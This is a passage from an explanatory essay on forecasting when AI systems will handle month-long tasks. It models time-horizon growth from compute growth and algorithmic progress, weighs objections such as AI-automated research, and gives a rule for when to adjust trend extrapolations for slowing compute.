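E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to using more of it, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if the growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. While compute grows as fast as it does now, A gets close to that rate within months.

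They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute. The growth rates then combine into

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89. With fivefold compute growth, the time horizon would double about every 178 days, fairly close to METR's 196.5 days for the data since 2019.

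If compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, its exponential growth rate would halve, and so would that of time horizons. Slower growth in training compute alone would reduce the growth rate of time horizons by 26%. The rest of the reduction would come from algorithms, which would improve at half the previous rate because compute for experiments would also grow more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. A single value of γ accounted for 91% of the variation in log time horizons within each group of results, and for 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model's compute was used. But the test covered only two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.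 The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it. Suppose a time horizon doubles twice a year for three years and then once every two years. A milestone eight doublings away takes seven years instead of four, and one ten doublings away takes eleven years instead of five. Each doubling after the slowdown adds a year and a half to the delay.

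If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays are longer still. In a version of the model that allows for this, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

### Objections to the model

The model is based on the claim that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Time horizons have probably grown faster since 2023, but the known data show no matching change in compute growth. At the multiplier of 0.89 horizon doublings per compute doubling, a horizon doubling time of 131 days would require compute to grow almost ninefold a year. Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed, and the model can't forecast whether it will continue.

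Recent results also shorten the delays. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 3.8 doublings short of a working month (about 167 hours). The time horizon would reach a working month in early 2028 at METR's long-run rate, or in mid-2027 at the rate since 2023. Both dates fall before or around the time OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow, so most of the four-year delay at 50% reliability disappears. The delay at 80% reliability would also shrink, but by less, because that milestone is further away.

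A more basic objection is that AI systems may take over AI research. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out runaway growth from software alone by assumption. They also consider a version that includes human researchers, weighted at 0.67 against 0.33 for compute. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

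In the same version, if AI systems counted as additional researchers, the effective research staff would have to grow about eightfold a year to offset a halving of fivefold compute growth. Such growth is conceivable because developers can copy AI systems, although running the copies also takes compute. The calculation assumes that more researchers can always make up for fewer experiments, which is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that there is a good chance limited compute would not hold back AI-driven research. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives much more weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. No one has directly tested either view at the relevant scale.

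### When to forecast from inputs

Sarma and colleagues think compute trends are useful for prediction because they follow from hardware economics and investment, but also call for independent tests of the models built on them. In hindcasts by Pimpale and colleagues, compute was not consistently a better predictor than release date. The two approaches give nearly the same forecast while compute grows steadily, as Moore's law and Wright's law do while production grows steadily.

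An input model is useful when the forecaster expects that growth to change. It is best to start with the observed trend in capability and adjust it only for the expected change in compute growth. Call the true change D and the typical error in predicting it s, both in doublings a year. Let r be the error in the multiplier as a fraction of its value. If the two errors are independent, the adjustment improves the forecast roughly when

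(s / D)² + r² < 1

This condition doesn't depend on the lead time. For example, suppose compute growth falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, which is a drop of one doubling a year, and the multiplier is 0.89. A forecast that ignores the drop will be 4.4 doublings too high after five years. If the forecaster predicts the drop to within half a doubling a year and knows the multiplier to within 40%, the forecast will typically be off by about 2.8 doublings. If compute growth doesn't change, adjusting in the same way adds an error of about 2.2 doublings.

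For forecasts up to two years ahead, direct extrapolation is usually the better choice. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the compute for that period is already under construction, and current plans imply little change in growth. At five years, limits on spending and chip production make a slowdown likely enough that the adjustment should help, even if the multiplier is poorly known.

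Building the whole forecast from separate estimates of compute growth, efficiency and returns to compute is riskier. If a forecaster takes k from one study and the efficiency rate from another, the errors in the two no longer offset each other as they do within a single fit. At γ = 0.454, assuming that efficiency improves 16-fold a year instead of threefold raises a five-year forecast by 5.5 doublings, more than the slowdown in the example would remove.

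Even the simple adjustment needs a current figure for compute growth, which developers no longer publish for most closed models. The practical substitutes are spending and data-centre power. These cover all of a developer's computing, including serving customers, so a forecaster also has to estimate how much goes to research and training.
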